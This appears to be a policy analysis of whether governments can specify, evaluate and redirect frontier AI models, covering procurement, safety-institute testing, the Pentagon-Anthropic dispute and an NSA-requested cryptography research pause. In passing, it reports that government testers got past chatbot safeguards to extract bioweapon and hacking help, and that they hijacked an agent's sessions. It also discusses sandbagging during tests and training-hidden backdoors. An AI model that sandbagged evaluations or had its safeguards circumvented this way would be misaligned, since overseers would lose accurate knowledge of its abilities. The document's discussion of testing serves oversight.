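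Agencies get some AI outside procurement, through free trials, grants, university partnerships or new features in software they already have. For example, GAO found that a supplier had added a chatbot to GSA's building-maintenance software without being asked. Nobody specifies or evaluates a tool that arrives this way unless someone notices it.

These interviews cannot show how common each practice is, and the Open Contracting Partnership has some interest in finding that governments need help buying AI, because it publishes a guide to doing so. But spending is growing. The Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* reports that Britain awarded 521 public contracts for AI in 2025, worth £1.17 billion in total, twice as much as the year before. That averages a little over £2 million per contract, which might pay for licenses and help with installing them but not for training a frontier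 model.

### Is the government a buyer?

The word "buyer" describes few of these arrangements well. An agency with a $1 Claude license is closer to a subscriber, because it pays for access to a product that the developer designed for other people and can change at any time. The Pentagon pays for prototypes, but it also provides test data and receives advice from its suppliers. No published terms have the government paying to train a frontier model to its own requirements, which the power-grid project would involve.

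Kettl's questions still apply to a subscriber, who has to know which product suits the job and whether it works, but a subscriber can do less with the answers. An agency that finds a serious flaw in a chatbot it subscribes to can report the flaw, put up with it or stop using the chatbot, but it can't order a new design as it could for a weapon under development.

### A small customer

No official figure shows how much of the developers' revenue comes from governments, but the known amounts are small. Breaking Defense calculated that the $200 million ceiling equaled 2 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, then about $10 billion. Spread over the agreement's two years, the ceiling would be 1 percent of annual revenue, and the $2 million on the public record is 0.02 percent. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so the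 same ceiling would be about 0.4 percent of that.

Federal AI spending is small compared with a leading developer's revenue. Federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year across all suppliers. Even if Anthropic had received all of that yearly spending, it would have made up only 4 percent of the company's revenue at the May 2026 rate. Federal spending has probably grown since 2024, but the developers' revenue has also grown very quickly. In 1958, by contrast, the Martin Company depended on military sales for almost all its business.

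An agency that is the sole funder of a rocket has more say than one buying AI, and the size of the payment is only part of the reason. The agency pays for the design before the rocket exists, reviews each stage and can withhold the next payment. The company usually has no other buyer for the rocket, so refusing a change puts most of its income at risk. A frontier developer has normally trained its model before an agency orders it, using money from investors and other customers. Suppose an agency wants a change that would cost the developer $30 million, and the developer expects to earn $5 million from the agency. The developer will refuse unless the agency covers the difference, even if the change would be worth $100 million to the public. The developer would also have to maintain a second version of the model or impose the change on customers who may not want it.

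The government has somewhat more influence over developers than the revenue it provides suggests. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon award mattered to OpenAI beyond its face value, and a developer may accept a poor deal to gain a reputation for security or to stay on good terms with officials who could regulate it. The government can also pay for the change it wants, but it would then have to know whether $30 million was a fair price.

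### What other customers test

President Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to buy commercial products wherever practicable. Kelman's view that a buyer need not know how to make a product is most convincing for commercial products, because other customers find many of the faults. In July 2025, xAI's Grok model praised Adolf Hitler after an update to its instructions, an incident Khlaaf discussed in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*. The posts spread widely online, so no agency needed an AI researcher to learn of the problem.

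Buyers can add fairly simple checks of their own. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to several companies' models, and GSA staff run the same tests on leading models over time to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. This takes some technical skill, but far less than judging how a developer trained the model.

Agencies can expect little help from other customers in finding faults in models used for classified work. Those customers do not have the data, cannot see the results and may not be using the same model. Anthropic, for example, offers the government separate Claude Gov models. If a model misreads a certain type of satellite image, only people cleared to see its output can find out. Khlaaf argues that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of suppliers' claims.

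An agency and the public can both miss rare dangers. Suppose a model gives useful help with an attack on a power grid once in every 100,000 requests for such help. An agency that makes 10,000 of these requests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. Millions of users might well trigger the failure, but those who wanted the help have no reason to report it. Finding it takes specialists who know which requests are most likely to produce it.

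Sometimes no other customer wants the same thing as the agency. FEMA officials expected their damage model to be less accurate on images from regions that were not in its training data, and a customer elsewhere could not have told them how it would perform in the next disaster area. The Pentagon would have the same difficulty with "minimal refusal rates". The document that The Intercept obtained does not specify which requests the model should accept. To turn the phrase into a requirement anyone could check, military and AI experts would have to list those requests and others that the model should still refuse, then decide how many mistakes of each kind to allow.

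## What happened when governments tested or redirected developers

The government specialists who could turn a phrase like "minimal refusal rates" into a checkable requirement mostly work on testing models. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its staff study whether a model can help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, whether it shows early signs of being able to copy itself, and how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

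### What the testers get to see

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four UK AISI experts testing a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make a biological weapon. They eventually got a detailed answer with the help of their own software. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Testers can examine a model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to examine it earlier, while the developer can still delay the release. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. In the power-grid project, a team with the same access could discover a dangerous ability but would have little basis for judging the company's estimate of how long retraining would take.

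Even a test with good access can mislead. Beaumont's staff have looked for ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A report that a model failed to break into a network therefore means little unless the testers also state how much computing power they gave the model.

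CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, did not need a developer's permission for some of its work. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it could study on its own machines because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. The leading American developers keep their best models on their own computers, so CAISI needed their permission to study those.

### A finding that changed a product

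In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws at first looked harmless because the product had other defenses, but the testers found they could take over a user's session by combining the flaws with a weakness in the model. In September, OpenAI reported that the attack had worked about half the time and that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

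UK AISI examined the safeguards against biological misuse in the same product and in GPT-5. OpenAI explained to the testers how the safeguards worked and switched some of them off so that the testers could examine the rest. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company changed its software or retrained its filters in response to some of them. Beaumont reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic that year revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in biological safeguards.

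Expertise made the difference in these cases because the institutes' testers knew something that OpenAI did not. Both institutes wanted a safer product, and OpenAI had good reason to listen because the flaws endangered its customers and were easy to fix. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *a* was close to 1. The cases are much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a government finding meant months of retraining or a canceled launch.

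The companies and the institutes also both benefit from describing their cooperation as a success. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its findings the companies acted on. According to The New York Times, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Developers may fix the reported gaps, but they keep releasing new models that have others.

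### Washington and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

The US government's response was less orderly. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury Department and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. The government wanted to know how exposed the country's banks and infrastructure were. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

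The NSA, meanwhile, was reportedly using the model that same month. So the US government had both access and expertise, but not in the agency that most needed to warn power companies. The government also had enough public warning to expect a model like Mythos, because a UK AISI report in December 2025 had described rapid growth in models' cyber abilities.

IFP, which was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, reports that policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI because too few experts are available to give them, and that the briefings they do get are "high-level and sanitized". A larger CAISI might have prepared the White House better, but it would not by itself have given CISA access to the model. IFP does not explain the delay in CISA's access, which could have come from Anthropic's caution, the government's slowness or both.

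### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after the Mythos announcement. He gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, adds that the three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

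Under the framework, the government can get up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compares this with a May draft that the administration had rejected. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Thirty days is ample time to look for weak safeguards, since UK AISI's team got past OpenAI's in six hours. It is probably too short to develop a new kind of test for an unexpected ability.

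The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Pillsbury also notes that the White House reportedly edited the text in response to industry concerns. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." The limit on the government's power was a political choice, and even a large team of government experts would have had to ask for access under these terms.

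The order also changed which experts had influence. CAISI was not one of the three bodies in charge of the benchmarks, although it had more public experience of testing frontier models than any other civilian agency. The final text did add the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials the agencies consult. There is a good case for the NSA's leading role, because it knows how real attackers work and can build tests from classified information, and secret tests are harder to cheat on.

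But secrecy makes it harder to use findings to improve products. Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter to two White House officials. OpenAI was able to fix ChatGPT Agent within a day because CAISI told it what was wrong. If the NSA found a similar flaw and kept it secret, perhaps to protect its methods, the flaw would remain in the product and only the government would know about it.

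### The halt to CAISI's publications

One week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as concerns about national security grew. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on June 26 about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because outside researchers and AI companies build on it. He singled out the DeepSeek evaluations, in which CAISI had warned businesses about security weaknesses in the company's models.

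By August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports. In November, ABC News reported that the center had still not resumed publishing and that the White House had not answered specific questions about it. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Officials could have had a legitimate reason for the halt, since a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack might help attackers choose their tools. But that reason applies much less to general comparisons between models, and it would justify removing details rather than stopping publication. The halt also hurts other government buyers. An official at the Department of Veterans Affairs choosing between two models could read a public CAISI report but probably not a classified one.

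Hiring more experts would not have ended the halt, because CAISI's staff already knew how to write these reports but could not overrule the White House. Their informal reporting to a White House office could make this problem better or worse. A tester who talks directly to the president's advisers may, within hours, get a dangerous finding to someone who can act on it. But if an adviser asks the tester to soften a finding, there may be no record of the request.

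Some of the government's influence over developers may be secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not name the models or give the reasons, and calls the arrangement something like a secret regulatory regime. If the account is accurate, developers have in practice accepted a government veto, even though the government disclaimed any power of preclearance in June. VandeHei also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models for dangers, but this overlooks what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

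### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The company argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that AI could make surveillance far more intrusive than existing law was written to address. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to do anything illegal, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military decisions.

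Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach an agreement before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's late February 2026 deadline. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for cases where an adversary might use a supplier to sabotage or spy on government systems.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law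 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic trains Claude and supplies its updates, so the government feared that the company could alter or disable the model during an operation it objected to. Anthropic answered that it could not access the model once the military was running it on a classified network.

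Excellent technical staff could have reduced the government's worry but not eliminated it. Government engineers can keep a fixed copy of a model on their own machines, test every update before installing it, and confirm that nothing connects the system to the company. These steps would prevent Anthropic from switching Claude off from outside, but they would not rule out behavior that a developer had hidden in the model during training. Testing for such backdoors is still an open research problem, according to IFP.

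The same worry applies to every frontier developer, since they all train and update their own models. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also limits surveillance of Americans, yet the Pentagon did not call OpenAI a supply-chain risk. The government could argue that a company that has openly refused to allow a use is more likely to interfere with that use. That may be so, but knowing how to train a model would not help an official much in judging whether to trust the company.

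The dispute over limits on use was about authority from the start. The Pentagon knew what it wanted and Anthropic understood the request, but more AI researchers in government could not have settled who should decide how the military uses a model. More expertise might have narrowed the disagreement over weapons, where the two sides could have agreed on reliability tests, but not the one over surveillance.

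The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and buy from its competitors, but it did not get Claude without the limits. Having other suppliers made it easy to leave Anthropic but did little to change the product. The Pentagon also did not leave completely, because the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos in April, after the designation.

### The cryptography request

In most of these episodes, the government knew less about the technology than the developer did. Cryptography is an exception because the NSA has made and broken codes since 1952 and employs some of the best people in the field. If expertise gives a government control, it should do so here.

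Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

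The discussions had begun in the summer. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

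The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. As of the next day, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Accounts differ on what the companies did next. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. On November 30, Anthropic published papers about a theoretical attack on a different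 kind of encryption. It may have finished that work before the pause, or the pause may have covered only part of its research.

In their joint statement, the companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They defended their research, arguing that defenders need time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement does not mention a pause. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and "who sees what when".

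Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical for developers to act responsibly, as they had promised in a voluntary agreement with the White House (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Clayton has led a White House task force on AI since October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

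The NSA's expertise gave the companies somewhere to take a finding that few other officials could have understood. It also let the agency ask for a halt to just one line of research, where a less expert agency might have ignored the finding or tried to stop far more. The NSA could also advise the public. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption and listed older methods to remove (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

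Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, called the NSA the most useful source of technical information that week, although he also said that much of the field regards the agency as hostile. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithm.

Companies with powerful models found and reported the weaknesses. As far as the public can tell, the NSA had not found them first, despite its expertise. It may have known about some of them and kept them secret, as a codebreaking agency has good reason to do. If it did not know about them, more than 70 years of expertise was not enough to keep the government ahead of developers even in the agency's own field.

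Expertise also did not settle who has the right to decide. According to the Reuters story in Geo News, the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look at any significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or who would enforce them. The government also had the NSA's expertise in the 1990s, when it tried and ultimately failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption.

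Foreign developers are the largest gap in the government's authority. Soghoian told Reuters that they would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a complete pause of that length would use up about two thirds of the lead. But a lead in general ability may not carry over to cryptography. The pause could also still be worthwhile if it gave banks and governments time to replace weak encryption before anyone published an attack.

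The companies' reasons for going along, if they did, are unclear. They may have respected the NSA's judgment. They may also have shared its fears, since they rely on the same encryption and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Anthropic also had reason to avoid another quarrel because it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Any of these motives could explain the pause, so it is weak evidence that expertise alone can redirect a developer.

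The NSA's aims also differ from those of some of the people it advises, because it spies on foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that endangers a bank may help the agency read an adversary's messages. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, so few independent cryptographers could judge whether the NSA was asking for the right thing. A highly expert buyer lets the government check a company's work, but leaves the public unable to judge what the government asks for.

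### How far these cases reach

These episodes are the ones that became public, so they may not be representative. Testers and companies announce the fixes they are proud of, and disputes come out when someone sues or talks to a reporter. If an official quietly asks for a change and the developer quietly makes it or refuses, the public may never learn of it. The models that VandeHei says the administration pulled back would be among the most informative cases, but they have not been named, so outsiders cannot examine what the NSA feared or whether it was right.

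Most of the episodes involved Anthropic, and most took place under one US administration within a year and a half. A different company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms, as several did, and a different administration might have let CAISI keep publishing. No episode was repeated with more or fewer experts in government, so it is hard to isolate the effect of expertise. The claim that expertise mattered is strongest for ChatGPT Agent, where a specific discovery led to a fix within a day.

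None of these governments was paying a developer to train a new model to its specifications. CAISI and UK AISI tested finished or nearly finished products, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on an existing product, and the NSA asked companies to stop. An official can ask a company to stop without knowing how it would do the work differently. The official in the power-grid project needs a model that is better at repairing systems but no better at attacking them. That official must judge which changes to the model's training might achieve this, and then whether the company has made them.

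## Whether governments could close the gap

A government without enough people to make such judgments can hire them, borrow them, rely on outside evaluators, or use AI to get more out of a small staff. The table roughly compares these options.

| Route | Yearly cost to the government | Time until useful | Tasks it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a testing team | $26 million to $155 million in US estimates | One to three years | Evaluating, and redirecting if some staff have trained large models |
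| Borrowing company engineers | Little, if their employers keep paying them | Months | Specifying |
| Sponsoring a research center | A few tens of millions of dollars or more | About 18 months | Specifying and evaluating |
| Outside auditors | Little, if developers pay | Months | Evaluating |
| AI tools | No good estimate | Possibly weeks | Evaluating |

### How Britain built its institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. Sunak later told The New York Times that the speed of AI development had surprised even them. The government set up a £100 million task force led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Hogarth later reported that the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when the work began that June. In November the task force became what is now UK AISI. The institute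 had about 30 technical staff by May 2024 and now has more than 100. Britain therefore built a useful team in about a year and a large one in less than three.

It did this without matching the companies' pay. UK AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call the job a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, 25, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. After Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

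Senior recruits can give up much more than salary by joining. Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his shares after taking the post, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed close to a valuation of $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth about $22 million at the second, before allowing for new shares issued to later investors.

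The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly UK AISI's ceiling, so pay alone cannot explain why Britain has the larger team. UK AISI has also had more money, the prime minister's support and freedom to publish much of its research. That freedom may matter a good deal to researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal for a new research center, notes that many leading industry researchers have sought university posts at far lower salaries because they wanted more freedom. If freedom to publish does matter to researchers, the White House made recruiting harder for CAISI when it stopped CAISI from publishing.

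American developers still pay far more than the government. According to the same proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the federal ceiling in total compensation, or about $390,000, and senior researchers receive five times the ceiling or more, or at least about $976,000. IFP wants CAISSI to pay its senior researchers through special federal scales for scientists and senior professionals, but those scales were capped at $225,700 in 2025, only 16 percent above the ordinary ceiling. Special hiring powers help more with speed than with pay, because they let an agency skip parts of the normal competition for a job.

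Paying 20 senior researchers five times the ceiling would cost about $16 million a year more than paying them the ceiling. The federal government could easily afford that. But Congress would have to accept civil servants who earn more than twice the president's salary, and some of the people CAISI most wants to hire could still earn more elsewhere.

### What $10 million buys

IFP starts its cost estimates for CAISSI with a salary of $195,200. It multiplies this by 1.8, based on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries, and gets about $350,000 per employee. At that rate, CAISSI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 experts.

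But those experts also need computers and outside help. IFP adds 10 percent for other overhead, then budgets another 10 percent of the total for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. The full cost per person is

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

so $10 million pays for 22 people. IFP also expects one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, which leaves 19 or 20 experts, or about three for each of CAISSI's six teams.

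IFP estimates that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new models for the most serious risks but would have little time to work with companies or foreign partners. An "equipped" version, at $84 million a year, could do everything the Trump administration's AI plan assigns to the center. At $454,000 per person, these budgets would pay for about 57 and 185 people.

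Britain's experience suggests that experts may cost more than this. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or up to £660,000 (about $890,000) per technical employee. The actual figure is lower, because some of the money goes to policy staff and grants for outside researchers, and the institute may have well over 100 technical staff. If CAISI spent $890,000 per technical employee, $84 million would support about 95 technical staff.

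*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a part-time policy fellow, gives a higher estimate. It proposes an expanded center with 80 to 150 technical staff, who would also warn the president directly about urgent AI threats.

| Proposal | Yearly amount | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, June 2026 | $20 million | None stated |
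| IFP, limited center | $26 million | None stated |
| IFP, equipped center | $84 million | None stated |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million | $155 million to $275 million |
| Withdrawn House amendment | $100 million | None stated |

Over five years, the expanded center would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion. Much of the difference from IFP's estimate comes from a highly secure computing facility. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 200,000 in a cluster xAI has used to train models, but it would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Without it, the center could not safely hold the weights and would have to skip some of the most revealing tests or run them on the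 developer's machines.

The estimates from Congress are rougher. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, said in January 2026 that the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). But his bill authorized $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which is less than IFP's limited version would cost. In June Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise this to $100 million, acknowledging that nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately.

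These sums are small for the US government. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter. Time is a bigger obstacle. The administration prepared its budget request for fiscal year 2027 before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the next regular budget begins in October 2027. If the center then took 18 months to reach full strength, it would do so in April 2029.

The Commerce Department could start sooner by moving money within NIST. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70 percent of it is flexible. Funding a well-equipped CAISSI would take about 11 percent of the flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. Other agencies could also pay CAISSI to run tests for them, which would probably make them think harder about what they wanted to know.

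### People on loan

Governments can borrow engineers from companies faster than they can hire them. NASA Force, for example, brings company engineers to NASA as part of the agency's effort to rebuild its own skills. According to Flying's *Dream of Building Rockets?*, a Senate committee approved a bill under which these assignments would last from three months to two years, or up to three years with renewals. The company would keep paying the engineer, who could not see information that might benefit the company or do "inherently governmental" work, a legal term for decisions that only public officials may make.

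These rules make sense, but they would exclude borrowed AI engineers from much of the work that matters most. An engineer on loan from Google could not examine OpenAI's unreleased model, because almost anything in it might help Google. The engineer also could not decide whether the power-grid model was good enough to accept. If Google was not bidding for the work, the engineer could explain how developers measure false alarms and point out requirements the official had forgotten.

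Sending government staff to work at developers may do more good in the long run. A CAISSI employee who spent a year on a developer's training team would learn why changes take as long as they do, much as Rickover's officers learned about reactors at Oak Ridge. The NASA bill allows such assignments and requires the employee to return for twice as long as they were away. It also limits employees on assignment to 2 percent of the workforce, which would be about 270 people at NASA but less than one at CAISSI. A developer would also have to let a government tester watch its most secret work.

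CAISI can also borrow staff from other agencies and, under an older law, from universities and nonprofits. IFP considers these loans too piecemeal to support even the limited version of the center.

### Laboratories and research centers

The Energy Department's national laboratories already have secure buildings and very large computers, which CAISSI could use while it waited for its own. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would give the Commerce and Energy departments a year to set up a joint program for testing AI systems. The departments could use the laboratories' experts and computers, and classified facilities if necessary.

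Young and Cantwell's bill also limits what the testers could learn. CAISSI would assess AI systems using public information and whatever companies chose to provide, and it would gain no new enforcement powers. If a company labeled information confidential, only the company and CAISSI could see it, though other agencies could get combined data that did not identify the company. This confidentiality might persuade developers to share more. But the rule, read literally, could prevent CAISSI from telling the official in charge of the power-grid project what it had learned about the company's model.

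Another option is a new federally funded research and development center for AI, similar to the Aerospace Corporation for missiles and satellites. A private organization would run it for the Commerce Department under a long-term contract. It could pay more than the civil service, hire faster and let researchers publish. A small version with a few dozen researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal. The proposal compares a full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which works mainly for the Defense Department and has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

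That comparison probably understates the cost of the full version. The Software Engineering Institute's budget comes to about $186,000 per employee, roughly half of IFP's $350,000, and IFP assumes only federal salaries. A center that tried to compete with AI companies on pay would employ far fewer than 700 people for $130 million.

Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. For example, the government first announced its plan for the National Cybersecurity center in April 2013 and chose an organization to run it in September 2014. Two or three generations of AI models might appear in that time.

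Commerce would also need its own experts even with a new center. Federal rules require a sponsoring agency to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work. The Federation of American Scientists would have CAISSI do this evaluation, so CAISSI would need considerable expertise before the center could supply what it lacks. Evaluation would still be easier with a center, because its staff would not profit from selling the grid model and could explain their reasoning openly to officials.

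### Auditors the developers choose

Developers have begun to let outsiders examine their work from inside. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar arrangements with METR and three other organizations. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

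These evaluators may see more of how a developer works than most government testers do. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government and can call on its legal powers. METR's staff cannot order Anthropic to change anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

The government has left outside auditing to the companies too. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised President Trump that they would strengthen their internal controls and have outsiders assess them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

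In December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The White House said, as quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

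Under this arrangement, the company chooses and pays the auditor and probably sets the scope of its work, and the company's own board reviews the results. The government may never see the full report. In November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

The companies and the White House also left the key terms undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that they did not state who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm could audit controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the Energy Department had the same problem when its officials rated contractors' systems "effective" without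 defining the word.

One remedy is to put an intermediary between developers and auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now depend on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. Auditors who did not rely on developers for future contracts could report unfavorable findings more freely.

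The government could then check the auditors by repeating some of their tests. Suppose an auditor runs 200 tests on a model and gets 10 of them wrong, through carelessness or dishonesty. If government testers repeat 40 of the 200, chosen at random, they have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of those 10. They would do a fifth of the auditor's work and would probably learn whether to trust the rest. Repeating tests does not reveal which tests the auditor should have run but did not. To find those, the government needs people who could have designed the audit themselves, though far fewer than it would need to carry out every audit.

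### Checking AI with AI

A small staff can already do a lot of testing with software. The UK AI Security Institute's program for getting past a chatbot's refusals automatically sent the chatbot thousands of questions. The institute also gives away many of its testing tools, including Inspect, so other governments do not have to build everything from scratch.

Capable AI models could take over work that still needs judgment. According to IFP, evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. A second model could read all of it and pass the most suspicious pages to a person. Models can also do some of the expert work. UK AISI found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled person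 would normally take. A tester could use the same ability to check whether a network's defenses work.

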